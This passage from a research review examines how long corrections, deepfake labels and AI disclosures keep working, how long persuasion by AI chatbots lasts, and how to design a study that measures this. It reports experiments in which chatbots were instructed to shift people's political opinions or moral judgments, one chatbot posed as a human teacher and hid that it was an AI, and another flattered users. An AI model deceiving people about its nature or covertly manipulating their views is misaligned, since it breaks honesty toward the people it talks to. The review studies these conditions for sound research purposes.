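Two weeks later the preference had returned, at 0.50 points, and it no longer depended on the kind of warning. The pattern was similar for Democrats and Republicans. People warned beforehand now believed the false headlines about as much as people warned afterwards; the difference of 0.14 points could be due to chance. But those warned beforehand believed the false headlines 0.29 points less than people who had seen the warning under the headline. When participants sorted all the headlines into true and false, they called an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines true, and the timing of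 the warning made no significant difference.

In this experiment, belief in the false headlines rose among people who had seen a warning before or while they read. Ratings of the true headlines stayed flat, so a general drift towards believing everything doesn't explain the rise. But the groups also became more alike because the "after" group gave its first ratings without a warning and its second after receiving a correction, so its belief may have fallen while the others' rose.

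Grady and colleagues let nobody go two weeks without a warning, because they did not want to leave people with invented accusations against politicians. At the delayed test they could therefore compare three kinds of warning with each other, but not with no warning. The differences between the three would look the same whether they all still lowered belief by half a point or no longer had any effect, so the test can't show whether the warnings still protected people.

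Participants' answers to the memory questions may explain why belief came back. Two weeks on, participants remembered the false headline from the first survey in 40% of responses, were unsure in 24% and did not remember it in 36%. In the group warned beforehand, those who were surer of having seen the headline believed it more, although one might expect them to remember the warning too and so reject the headline. Perhaps the headline felt familiar and the warning didn't come to mind, but Grady and colleagues did not ask whether participants remembered the warning. One participant in five also remembered seeing at least one of the stories outside the survey, which was impossible but is the kind of mistake that source-monitoring research predicts. Belief rose more among these participants.

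### Does a correction work better afterwards?

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), 2,683 people across two experiments rated 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Three groups saw a "true" or "false" tag for every headline, one group just before reading it, one while reading it, and one just after rating it. A control group, which Grady and colleagues did not have, saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

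Tags shown after the headline worked best. Compared with the control group, they reduced wrong judgments a week later by 25.3%, while tags shown with the headline reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased wrong judgments by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the second. Brashier and colleagues think the late tags acted as feedback. In their view, people who have just given an answer are surprised to learn that it was wrong, or that a hesitant guess was right, and so remember the feedback.

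The advantage of waiting is less clear for false headlines alone. On a four-point scale, late tags lowered belief in them by 0.12 points and simultaneous tags by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Early tags did not significantly lower belief. Much of the late tags' advantage came from true headlines, which people believed more after a "true" tag. Platforms that label only AI content have no equivalent of that tag, so they would gain less from waiting than the 25.3% suggests.

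A reduction of 0.12 points is also just 4% of the scale. It is the difference from the control group a week later, so it shows that some protection remained. It doesn't show how much protection had faded, or whether belief in the false headlines had risen since the first session, because it doesn't compare the two sessions.

The two experiments had conflicting results on early warnings. After a week, Brashier and colleagues found that people warned beforehand believed false headlines more than people corrected afterwards, by 0.165 points, or 5.5% of the scale. Grady and colleagues found that people warned beforehand believed false headlines slightly less. Their experiment was much smaller, but the 95% margin of error around their result excludes a 5.5% difference in the other direction, so the experiment's size probably doesn't fully explain the conflict.

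Both studies showed the warning before the headline, but the warnings were quite different. Grady and colleagues covered the story with a strongly worded warning that people had to click away, and used it for only three of 15 headlines. Brashier and colleagues put a short tag before each of 36 headlines. People who have just read the word "false" may pay little attention to the headline that follows, and so not remember it as false. A warning that people must click away is harder to ignore, and a rare one is more surprising than one of 36. If this explanation is right, how much people notice a warning matters more than its position, but no experiment has varied both, so this remains a guess.

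Brashier and colleagues' result can also be reconciled with the sleeper-effect experiments, in which belief rebounded only when the cue came late. Those experiments measured how much belief rose from its initial level, while Brashier and colleagues measured its level after a week. A late correction could lower belief so much at first that it rebounds more but still ends up lower than after an earlier one.

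### Remembering that there was a correction

If people go back to believing a false headline because they no longer remember the correction, a more memorable correction should last longer. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, compared three correction formats. A participant might read that the price of gasoline rose 25% in the first half of 2018, when it had risen 15%. The correction then showed the 25% headline labeled false, the 15% headline labeled true, or both, one after the other.

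Participants rated how accurate the original headline was and how sure they were that they had seen a correction of it. They gave both ratings immediately and again after about a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

Over the week, belief in the corrected headlines rose, and the more people stopped recognising that there had been a correction, the more it rose. The change therefore did not come only from a loss of belief in the uncorrected headlines. Beliefs stayed more accurate when people recognised a correction with high confidence. When they were less sure, Wahlheim and colleagues found that beliefs improved less and sometimes became less accurate than before. The format that gave both the false and the true version lowered belief most and left the most people confident that they had seen a correction.

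In an earlier experiment that Wahlheim and colleagues describe, people who didn't remember the corrections a month after reading them had similarly drifted back towards their original beliefs, but not beyond them.

Remembering a correction may help keep beliefs accurate, but Wahlheim and colleagues could not test this directly because they randomly assigned only the format of the corrections, not whether people remembered them. Someone who finds a headline implausible a month later may also infer that it had a correction, just as people guess that a text came from an AI. The most effective format took 16 seconds to view, compared with 8 for the others, so the extra time may explain part of its success. Everyone answered a question about the corrections right after reading them, which may have made them easier to remember than they would normally be.

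With those reservations, we can learn about AI labels from the correction formats. A plain deepfake label resembles the format that marks the false version without offering a replacement. In a pilot study, people recognised corrections in that format the least.

However, a longer warning doesn't automatically work better. In *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), 215 people judged news claims before and after seeing either a plain warning tag or an explanation of why a claim was false. Their accuracy on false claims changed as follows. The later figures are the starting values plus the reported long-term gains.

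| Group | Before | Immediately after | Long-term test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning tag | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| Explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |

Both groups slipped by a few points, accepting somewhat more false claims than immediately after the warning. The long-run effects of explanations and tags did not differ significantly. A control group that saw neither went from 40% to 38% in the first session, so the initial gains did not come from practice.

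These results needn't contradict those of Wahlheim and colleagues. An explanation of what is wrong with a claim may leave people with nothing new to believe, whereas "15%, not 25%" gives them an answer to remember. That would fit the idea that a correction works better when it replaces the false belief with a correct one. But since nobody compared the two kinds of added text, the difference could equally come from the headlines or the participants.

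### Reminders

The best evidence that something can prolong a correction's effect comes from *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 6,983 people. In the first, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, participants saw claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The fact-checks changed participants' reported beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded two weeks later.

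Two measurements can show that an effect has faded but not when. In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues therefore also randomly assigned how long after the fact-check each participant answered. The participants read fact-checks of the claims that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. According to the Harvard summary, the effect weakened about five to seven days after the fact-check. Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), an account from Song's research group, describes the weakening as starting almost at once. Both accounts can be right if the effect shrinks gradually and the loss becomes clear only after several days.

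After the fact-check, some participants received "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the fact-check. People who received the reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. Chae and colleagues assigned the reminders at random, so this is stronger evidence than the link between memory and accuracy in Wahlheim and colleagues' data.

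The reminder's success also suggests why corrections fade. If people had completely forgotten the fact-check, a reminder that didn't repeat it should have had little effect. Yonsei Comm SSK concludes that people may still know the truth when it is no longer "top of mind", which resembles dissociation. However, a reminder that arrives within days may also prevent forgetting, so this result doesn't prove that people would still have remembered the fact-check two weeks later without it.

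The researchers describe people as falling back into their old beliefs, which implies that belief in the false claims rose after the correction. But uncorrected people may also have heard these election claims rebutted elsewhere within the two weeks, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

### A deepfake label on a real speech

None of these warnings mentioned AI. One experiment with a delay did test a warning that mentioned it, but on a genuine video. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed Dutch participants a clip of Frans Timmermans, then a European Commissioner, speaking about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then read an invented fact-check saying that the video was a deepfake that used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth, and that the climate lobby had manipulated it to hide the truth. Others read a milder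 fact-check saying that the video contained inaccurate claims. The rest saw no fact-check at first, and some of them received one three days later. The analysis covers the 788 people who took part on both occasions.

Both accusations made the genuine video less credible. The deepfake accusation lowered its credibility no more than the milder one did, perhaps because participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 for credibility without an accusation and about 3.8 with either one.

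After three days, the groups that had read an accusation in the first session still found the video less credible than the control group did. Ratings in the accusation groups had hardly changed, while the control group's had fallen somewhat, so any narrowing of the gap came from the control group.

This is encouraging for the use of deepfake labels, though it suggests that a false label on real speech could also last. However, three days is a short delay, since by the Harvard summary's estimate fact-checks weaken noticeably only after five to seven. The notice also went well beyond naming AI as the source, alleging fabrication and supplying a culprit and a motive. Finally, two groups already differed significantly in the first session, when they had seen exactly the same material, so chance may account for some of the later gap.

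Support for the Green Deal did not differ significantly between the groups on either day. As with the article about basic income, everyone saw the message, so it is unclear whether the message persuaded anyone, and there may have been no persuasion to prevent.

### Making a label last

Reminders have the strongest support, but the ones that worked would need changing for AI labels. A prompt to think about accuracy can help people recall a fact-check they have read, but an "AI-generated" label gives them no verdict on accuracy to recall. Thinking harder about whether colleges should pay athletes also won't reveal who wrote the argument. The reminder would probably have to restate the label. A platform could do that, since it has a record of which labelled posts each user has seen, but it would have to do so within days, and repeatedly if people need protection for longer than the two weeks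 Chae and colleagues studied.

The case for labels that give a reason is weaker. In one experiment, the effects of explanations lasted no longer than those of plain tags. In another, corrections that supplied the true fact did better, but people also looked at them for longer. The most promising label for a deepfake would therefore identify what is fake and also provide the truth, for example by linking to what the politician really said that day. For an AI-written argument, there is often no true version to supply. A label could list the figures somebody has checked, but that would make it partly a veracity warning.

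Platforms could also repeat the label whenever the content reappears. Participants in Grady and colleagues' study believed the false headlines again when they saw them without a warning, and Grady and colleagues point out that the first judgment matters most if a company can ensure the content is always labeled. No experiment described here showed the label again at the delayed test. Still, repeating it looks safe, given that fact-checks did not increase belief even among people who had never heard the claim. In practice, though, a copied video or a reworded post may lose its label.

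A warning that covers the content might avoid part of the problem if it leads people to skip the content, because it wouldn't matter how soon those people forgot the warning. Grady and colleagues made everyone click through and read the headline, so they could not measure how many people would have skipped it.

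## How long persuasion by AI lasts, and whether knowing it was AI matters

A label needs to work only for as long as the persuasion would last. If a chatbot changed people's minds for just a day, it would hardly matter that they had forgotten the label a week later. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, nearly all experiments ask for people's opinions only right after the AI has made its case. A few teams have asked again, between ten days and ten months later. In most of these follow-up studies, people knew or could probably tell that they were dealing with an AI, so the results also bear on whether that knowledge stops the persuasion from lasting.

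### Political opinions after a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The average conversation took nine minutes. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to rate the position again. The effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured against a control group, was still 36% of its original size for conversations about ten issues and 42% for conversations about a much wider range of issues.

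These figures may not hold for written arguments such as the one about college athletes. In the same experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word text by the same model.

Most participants probably realised that they were talking to an AI, as nearly everyone did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later borrowed the procedure.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran a similar study during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for one of them. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump, while Trump voters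 who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris.

Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. If both groups kept that share, the Harris voters were still about 1.3 points closer to Trump and the Trump voters about 0.8 points closer to Harris. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they knew more than an AI label would have told them.

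Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that more of the effect lasted. In December 2024 they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue to some participants that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. Of the 5,198 participants, 3,412 (66%) answered the questions again five weeks later.

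On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college funding by 0.363 points at first and by 0.206 points at the delayed test, so 57% of the effect remained. For the teacher's video, 56% remained. Less of the chatbot's effect lasted on the tuition question alone, where it raised the share of supporters by 15.5 percentage points at first and by 6.9 at the delayed test, or 45% of the initial effect.

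### Beliefs that stayed changed

Some effects have lasted better than these. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found compelling and explain why they believed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), 72% of those asked described one. The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of this group to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo.

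In a study of 2,190 conspiracy believers, conversations with a chatbot lowered belief by 20% on average. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the reduction lasted at least two months. The researchers checked after about ten days and again at two months. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, since Boissin and colleagues describe the messages in this line of research as coming expressly from a language model.

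It isn't clear why these beliefs stayed changed when political opinions drifted back. One possible reason is that the model answered the particular evidence each person had given, so people had a specific reply to remember. Fact-checkers also rated 99% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. Another possibility is that voters hear from both sides every day, while someone who has given up a theory about a decades-old assassination may rarely hear it defended again. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

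*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found an effect that held up, on people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. In an experiment with 400 people, a conversation with an AI raised scores for this readiness by 0.187 points relative to a control group, and the difference was still 0.187 points two weeks later. The margin of error on the change between the two tests was about 0.09 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out that the effect shrank or grew by up to about half.

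Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments grew stronger over two weeks. In their small study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had judged an act harshly, and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. Participants knew they were talking to chatbots, but not that one had been instructed to change their ratings.

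Forty-seven people returned for a delayed test after 14 to 16 days. In cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the delayed test. The second drop could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the cases that participants had discussed neutrally also fell by 0.20 points over the whole period. Relative to these neutral cases, the chatbot lowered ratings by 0.47 points at both the immediate and delayed tests.

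When the chatbot had argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. This comparison included only 26 people, and the second increase was again not significant. The study therefore gives some evidence that the change lasted two weeks, but no good evidence that it grew.

Extreme ratings usually drift towards the middle, which would look like persuasion in this design, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but people can still like someone they know is trying to change their mind.

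### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from an experiment in which nobody told participants what they were talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. British participants exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human, who argued for one of ten policy positions. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The humans included ordinary members of the public, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

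In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 (69%) rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations measured both times, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

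The AI was therefore still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but both figures are very uncertain. The confidence intervals suggest a range of about 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for the humans. The AI's effect may have stayed detectable for longer simply because it was larger at the start.

People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the same statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate test.

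Together with the one-month follow-ups, these results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, roughly as it did in the first month of the 2025 experiment, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 2026 follow-up found that 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

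The persistence also helps us interpret the immediate results. Participants who have just talked to a chatbot may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain why people still give a different answer months later.

In a separate experiment on behaviour, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. But when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

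The researchers also avoided asking participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most people took part in several conversations and the question could have made them suspicious in the later ones. Many may have guessed anyway, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

In one condition, the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater. Participants then rated it as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 points less. The slower version also made a third as many factual claims (about 12 per conversation instead of 37), so this result doesn't mean that people prefer to hear arguments from machines.

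### What follows if people knew

The follow-ups differ in what participants knew about their partner, as the table shows.

| Study | What participants knew | Delay | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | It was a chatbot, but not that it had an aim | 2 weeks | About all of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Probably that it was an AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | It was an AI and would try to persuade them | 1 month | About a third |
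| Chen and colleagues | Half heard that it was an AI, half that it was a human teacher | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Costello and colleagues | It was an AI | 2 months | A lasting 20% drop in belief |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Nobody told them, but many may have guessed | 5–10 months | 14% |

Knowing that a message comes from an AI doesn't make people immune to lasting persuasion. The voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and knew its aim, yet they were still slightly closer to the other side's candidate a month later. The conspiracy believers chose their own theory and explained why they believed it, and talking with an AI still weakened their belief for at least two months.

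It is harder to say whether knowing about the AI reduced the lasting effect, because Lin and colleagues had no comparison group that talked to the same chatbot believing it was a human volunteer. The Harris voters ended up about 1.3 points closer to Trump. If such a group had also ended up 1.3 points closer, knowing about the AI would have made no difference. If it had ended up 2.6 points closer, knowing would have halved the lasting effect. Both possibilities fit the results. In the notation for protection, they measured L, the effect on people who knew, but not U, the effect on people who didn't.

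The 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, comes close to measuring U, since nobody told participants about the AI, but it has no group that received a label. We can't calculate the difference between U and L by taking them from separate experiments, because the topics, models and delays differ. We also can't treat the human persuaders as a substitute for an unlabeled AI, because they wrote different and much shorter messages.

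These studies also show no sign of an absolute sleeper effect. In the three large studies that measured political opinions after about a month, the chatbots' influence shrank considerably. But these studies were a poor test for a rebound, because knowing that a policy chatbot is an AI seems to reduce its persuasiveness little, if at all.

People who knew about the AI during the conversation may not still have had it in mind at the delayed test, since participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study often lost track of a chatbot's ideas within a week. An effect could therefore persist among people who knew either because they never minded that the source was an AI or because they did mind but no longer think of it.

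### An AI assistant or a teacher called Nicole

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign an AI label at random and measure belief again after a delay. No published experiment seems to have done this with a plain AI label on a persuasive message, although one may be under way. Two related studies included delayed tests but varied something other than a plain AI label. Hameleers and Marquart studied false accusations that a genuine speech was a deepfake. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) followed up with 287 people about two months after a conversation about sustainable shopping, but it compared a typed chatbot with talking avatars, all of them openly AI.

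Part of the study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment. They randomly assigned people to one of two versions of their chatbot. One introduced itself as Claude, an AI assistant. The other claimed to be Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, Texas, and had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. Both versions argued for the same tuition policy, used largely the same guidelines for persuasive conversation, and ran on the same model.

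At the immediate test, the two versions were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.00 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.033). Five weeks later, the "Nicole" version was more persuasive by 0.018 points (standard error 0.038), which could easily be chance. About 35% of each group had dropped out by then, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have hidden a large difference.

The delayed result is less conclusive than it looks, because the persuasive effect had shrunk while the margin of error had not. With 95% confidence, Nicole's true lead after five weeks could have been as large as 0.09 points. The average effect across the two versions was 0.206 points, so a lead of that size would mean about 0.25 points for Nicole and 0.16 for the AI assistant. Disclosing that it was an AI could therefore have removed more than a third of the effect that remained after five weeks, compared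 with at most about a sixth of the effect on the first day.

The comparison also isn't quite the one we need, because the chatbot falsely told the other group that it was human and claimed a job that lends weight to opinions about education. This should make the AI version look less persuasive than it would beside an unlabelled chatbot. In that respect, the lack of a difference is fairly strong evidence that AI identity mattered little for this topic.

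Other details could have hidden a real effect. The AI assistant wrote a median of 286 words per conversation, compared with Nicole's 233. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade better when they provide more information, so the extra words may have made up for some distrust of the AI. It is also unclear how many participants believed Nicole was human. Chen and colleagues don't list a question about this among their outcomes, and in the script printed in their appendix, Nicole's greeting begins with the words "AI Assistant". If participants saw those words, the deception can't have worked very well. Even in a more careful deception, where Boissin and colleagues introduced a language model as an "expert", 21% of participants suspected that it was an AI.

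The experiment can't show whether protection from the labels fades, because the labels gave none on the first day. It could only have revealed a difference that appeared later, and it found no sign of one.

Ballot and colleagues had a chatbot argue against health conspiracy theories and told participants that it was either an AI or a person. The stated source mattered at first. Compared with a control group, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7.9 points out of 100 when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person. The gap may be somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to convince in general.

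If the gap is real, the label reduced the chatbot's effect by more than two-fifths. That is a loss for public health in this case, but it also means the label's effect is large enough to test whether it fades. If the people who knew about the AI had caught up with the others a month later, it would have been the first direct sign that an AI label's effect wears off. But Ballot and colleagues measured belief only once after the conversation, in the same session.

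## How to run a study that tests whether protection lasts

Researchers could run the missing experiment with ordinary online surveys, but they would need more people than most label studies have had, and a label that works on the first day. They should start with a one-session pilot study to check that the message persuades people who see no label and that the label reduces this effect. The AI labels on policy arguments would fail the second check. Deepfake warnings, intent disclosures and labels on chatbots that people would otherwise take for humans are better candidates.

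Researchers should also use the pilot to settle an ethical problem, because some participants will go a month without learning that they saw a deepfake. Grady and colleagues avoided this by warning everyone, but that left them without an unwarned group for comparison. Researchers can instead invent the person in the video, as Clark and Lewandowsky did, or use accurate arguments, as Gallegos and colleagues did. In either case, they can explain everything to participants after the last test.

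### The groups

Researchers then randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. No message
2. The message without a label
3. The message with an AI label
4. The message with the AI label and a stronger disclosure, such as what the system is trying to make people believe

People in the first group should spend about as long on an unrelated task as the other groups spend on theirs, so that they are equally likely to come back. If the plain label does nothing, researchers can still use the fourth group to learn whether the stronger disclosure's protection fades. Any screening for inattentive participants should happen before random assignment, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so that the label cannot affect who gets excluded.

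The main outcome has to be belief in the message, because a label can change what people think of an AI without changing how much it sways them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three notices on a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain AI disclosure did not significantly change any perception of the chatbot. The two notices that warned about its flattery lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that the warnings protected people.

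### The same people twice, or different people

Testing the same people at each delay is much cheaper, because researchers can compare each person's earlier and later answers. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide any fading of the protection.

Some evidence suggests that this risk is small. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports six studies in which repeated questions made estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias. However, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cautions that all six used convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. In the sleeper-effect literature, Kumkale and Albarracín found no detectable difference between experiments that retested the same people and experiments that tested new ones, but only about 11 of their 72 data sets tested new people. Retesting also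 has a practical drawback, because people drop out of long studies and, as *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out, the promised precision assumes that the design doesn't reduce the number of participants.

Testing different people at each delay prevents participants from repeating their earlier answers, but it requires about four times as many people. A sensible compromise is to test most participants twice and a smaller random group only after the delay. If both groups give similar answers at the delayed test, the first test probably had little effect on later answers.

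Two delayed tests, perhaps after a week and after a month, would be better than one. The effect of fact-checks seems to weaken noticeably within the first week, and a single late test could miss a rebound that had already faded.

### What to ask, and in what order

At the delayed test, researchers should ask about belief before they mention AI or labels. Someone who reads "Did an AI write this argument?" may remember the label and then give a more sceptical answer than they otherwise would have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for opinions first and about the label last. The survey invitation shouldn't remind people of the label either. In about half of the older sleeper-effect data sets, researchers ran the follow-up in a different setting and presented it as part of a separate study.

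The same problem arises in the first session, since people who answer a question about the label on day one may remember it for longer. Researchers could ask only a random subgroup that they don't plan to contact again. They need those answers because people don't always take in a notice. Only 79.1% of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure recalled it correctly minutes after the conversation. If half of the participants recalled such a notice a month later, researchers would need the initial recall rate to know how many had forgotten it.

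After people state their belief, researchers can ask what they remember of the message and then of the label. The unlabelled group should answer too, because some people falsely remember seeing a label. Only 22% of Kumkale and Albarracín's data sets measured memory for the discounting cue. In the 11 data sets with usable figures, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered the cue. But the experiments where fewer people remembered it were also mostly those in which the cue came last, so forgetting may not explain the larger rise.

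Comparing people who remember the label with people who have forgotten it can be misleading, because researchers did not assign them to remember or forget. Those who remember may have paid more attention, and attentive people may respond differently to the message itself.

A reinstatement condition avoids this problem. Just before the belief question, researchers remind a random half of the returning participants that an AI made the message. The other half should get a reminder of the message alone ("Last month you read an argument about paying college athletes"), because otherwise the reminder would refresh the argument as well as the label. Researchers should also tell some of the unlabelled group, for the first time, that the message came from an AI. If this news lowers their belief as much as the reminder lowers the labelled group's belief, the reminder is probably acting as new information.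 If the reminder has a larger effect than the news, the labelled group had probably kept some memory of the label.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the gap and on how widely opinions vary:

*n* = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation, assumed here to be 25 points on a 100-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 24.5 in their pilot. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a gap when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

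For a gap of 6 points, roughly what the intent disclosure achieved, the formula gives 2 × 625 × 7.84 / 36, or about 272 people per group. A gap of 2 points is a third as large, so detecting it takes nine times as many people, about 2,450 per group. If 30% drop out before the delayed test, roughly the rate in the longer follow-ups of AI persuasion, researchers have to recruit 3,500 per group.

To test whether the gap has shrunk in the same people, we need the standard deviation of each person's change:

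SD of change = SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two measurements. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that a correlation of 0.5 makes the two standard deviations equal, so we can keep using 25. Detecting a fall in the gap from 6 points to 2, a change of 4, then takes about 613 people per group. With a correlation of 0.42, the average in Kumkale and Albarracín's data, it takes about 710.

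| Aim | People per group who answer | Recruited per group, with 30% dropout before the delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 6-point gap at the immediate test | 272 | 272 |
| Detect a 2-point gap at the delayed test | 2,450 | 3,500 |
| Detect a fall from 6 to 2 points in the same people | 613 | 876 |
| Detect the same fall with different people at each test | 2,450 (1,225 at each test) | 2,975 |
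| Show that a delayed gap is smaller than 2 points | 2,680 | 3,820 |

A study with 613 people per group would probably detect a fall in protection, but it couldn't show whether the label had stopped working. Suppose the message's effect on unlabelled readers falls from 12 points to 4 within a month. A label that still removes half of that effect now gives 2 points of protection, and a label that has stopped working gives none. Protection has fallen in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers need to distinguish 2 points from zero, which takes 2,450 people per group. Even then, their estimate of the share of the effect that the label removes would be roughly 50%, give or take 30 percentage points.

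Longer delays require larger samples. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect was 1.9 points after five to ten months. If a label halved that effect, the labeled and unlabeled groups would differ by about one point, and detecting that difference would take about 9,800 people per group. A delay of a month therefore seems more realistic than a year.

Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they also ask for opinions before the message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, adjusting for earlier opinions reduced the unexplained spread from 27 points to 19, which roughly halves the number of participants needed for an immediate test. The reduction gets smaller as opinions drift. If the correlation between earlier and later opinions were 0.42, the number needed would fall only from 2,450 to about 2,020.

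The study would need 14,000 people for the four main groups of 3,500, plus more for the reminder groups, since people who get a reminder can't count towards the main comparison. That would be a large study, but the 2025 experiments on conversational AI by Hackenburg's team had almost 77,000 participants.

### People who don't come back

Dropout can bias a study's results as well as shrink its sample. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people often quit online experiments, and quit some conditions more than others. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples. People who had to justify their position on gun control ended up looking more supportive of it than people who wrote nothing. But 36% of those asked for a justification had quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had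 quit the other group, so the difference could have appeared without anyone changing their mind.

People who distrust AI might be annoyed by the label and ignore the follow-up survey. The labelled group would then increasingly consist of people who don't mind AI, and protection would seem to fade even if nobody had forgotten anything.

*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) reviewed 131 articles from a journal of political science experiments. Sixty percent never mentioned dropout, and only three articles clearly analysed and accounted for it. The guide recommends plotting when people drop out, separately for each group. Dropout before the message mainly limits whom the results apply to, whereas dropout afterwards can distort the comparison between groups.

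Researchers can calculate how bad the distortion could be, but this doesn't help much when the gap between groups is small. The most cautious method is to assume that everyone missing from one group would have given the highest possible answer and everyone missing from the other the lowest, and then to assume the reverse. If 30% of each group is missing and answers are on a 100-point scale, the range of possible gaps is 60 points wide.

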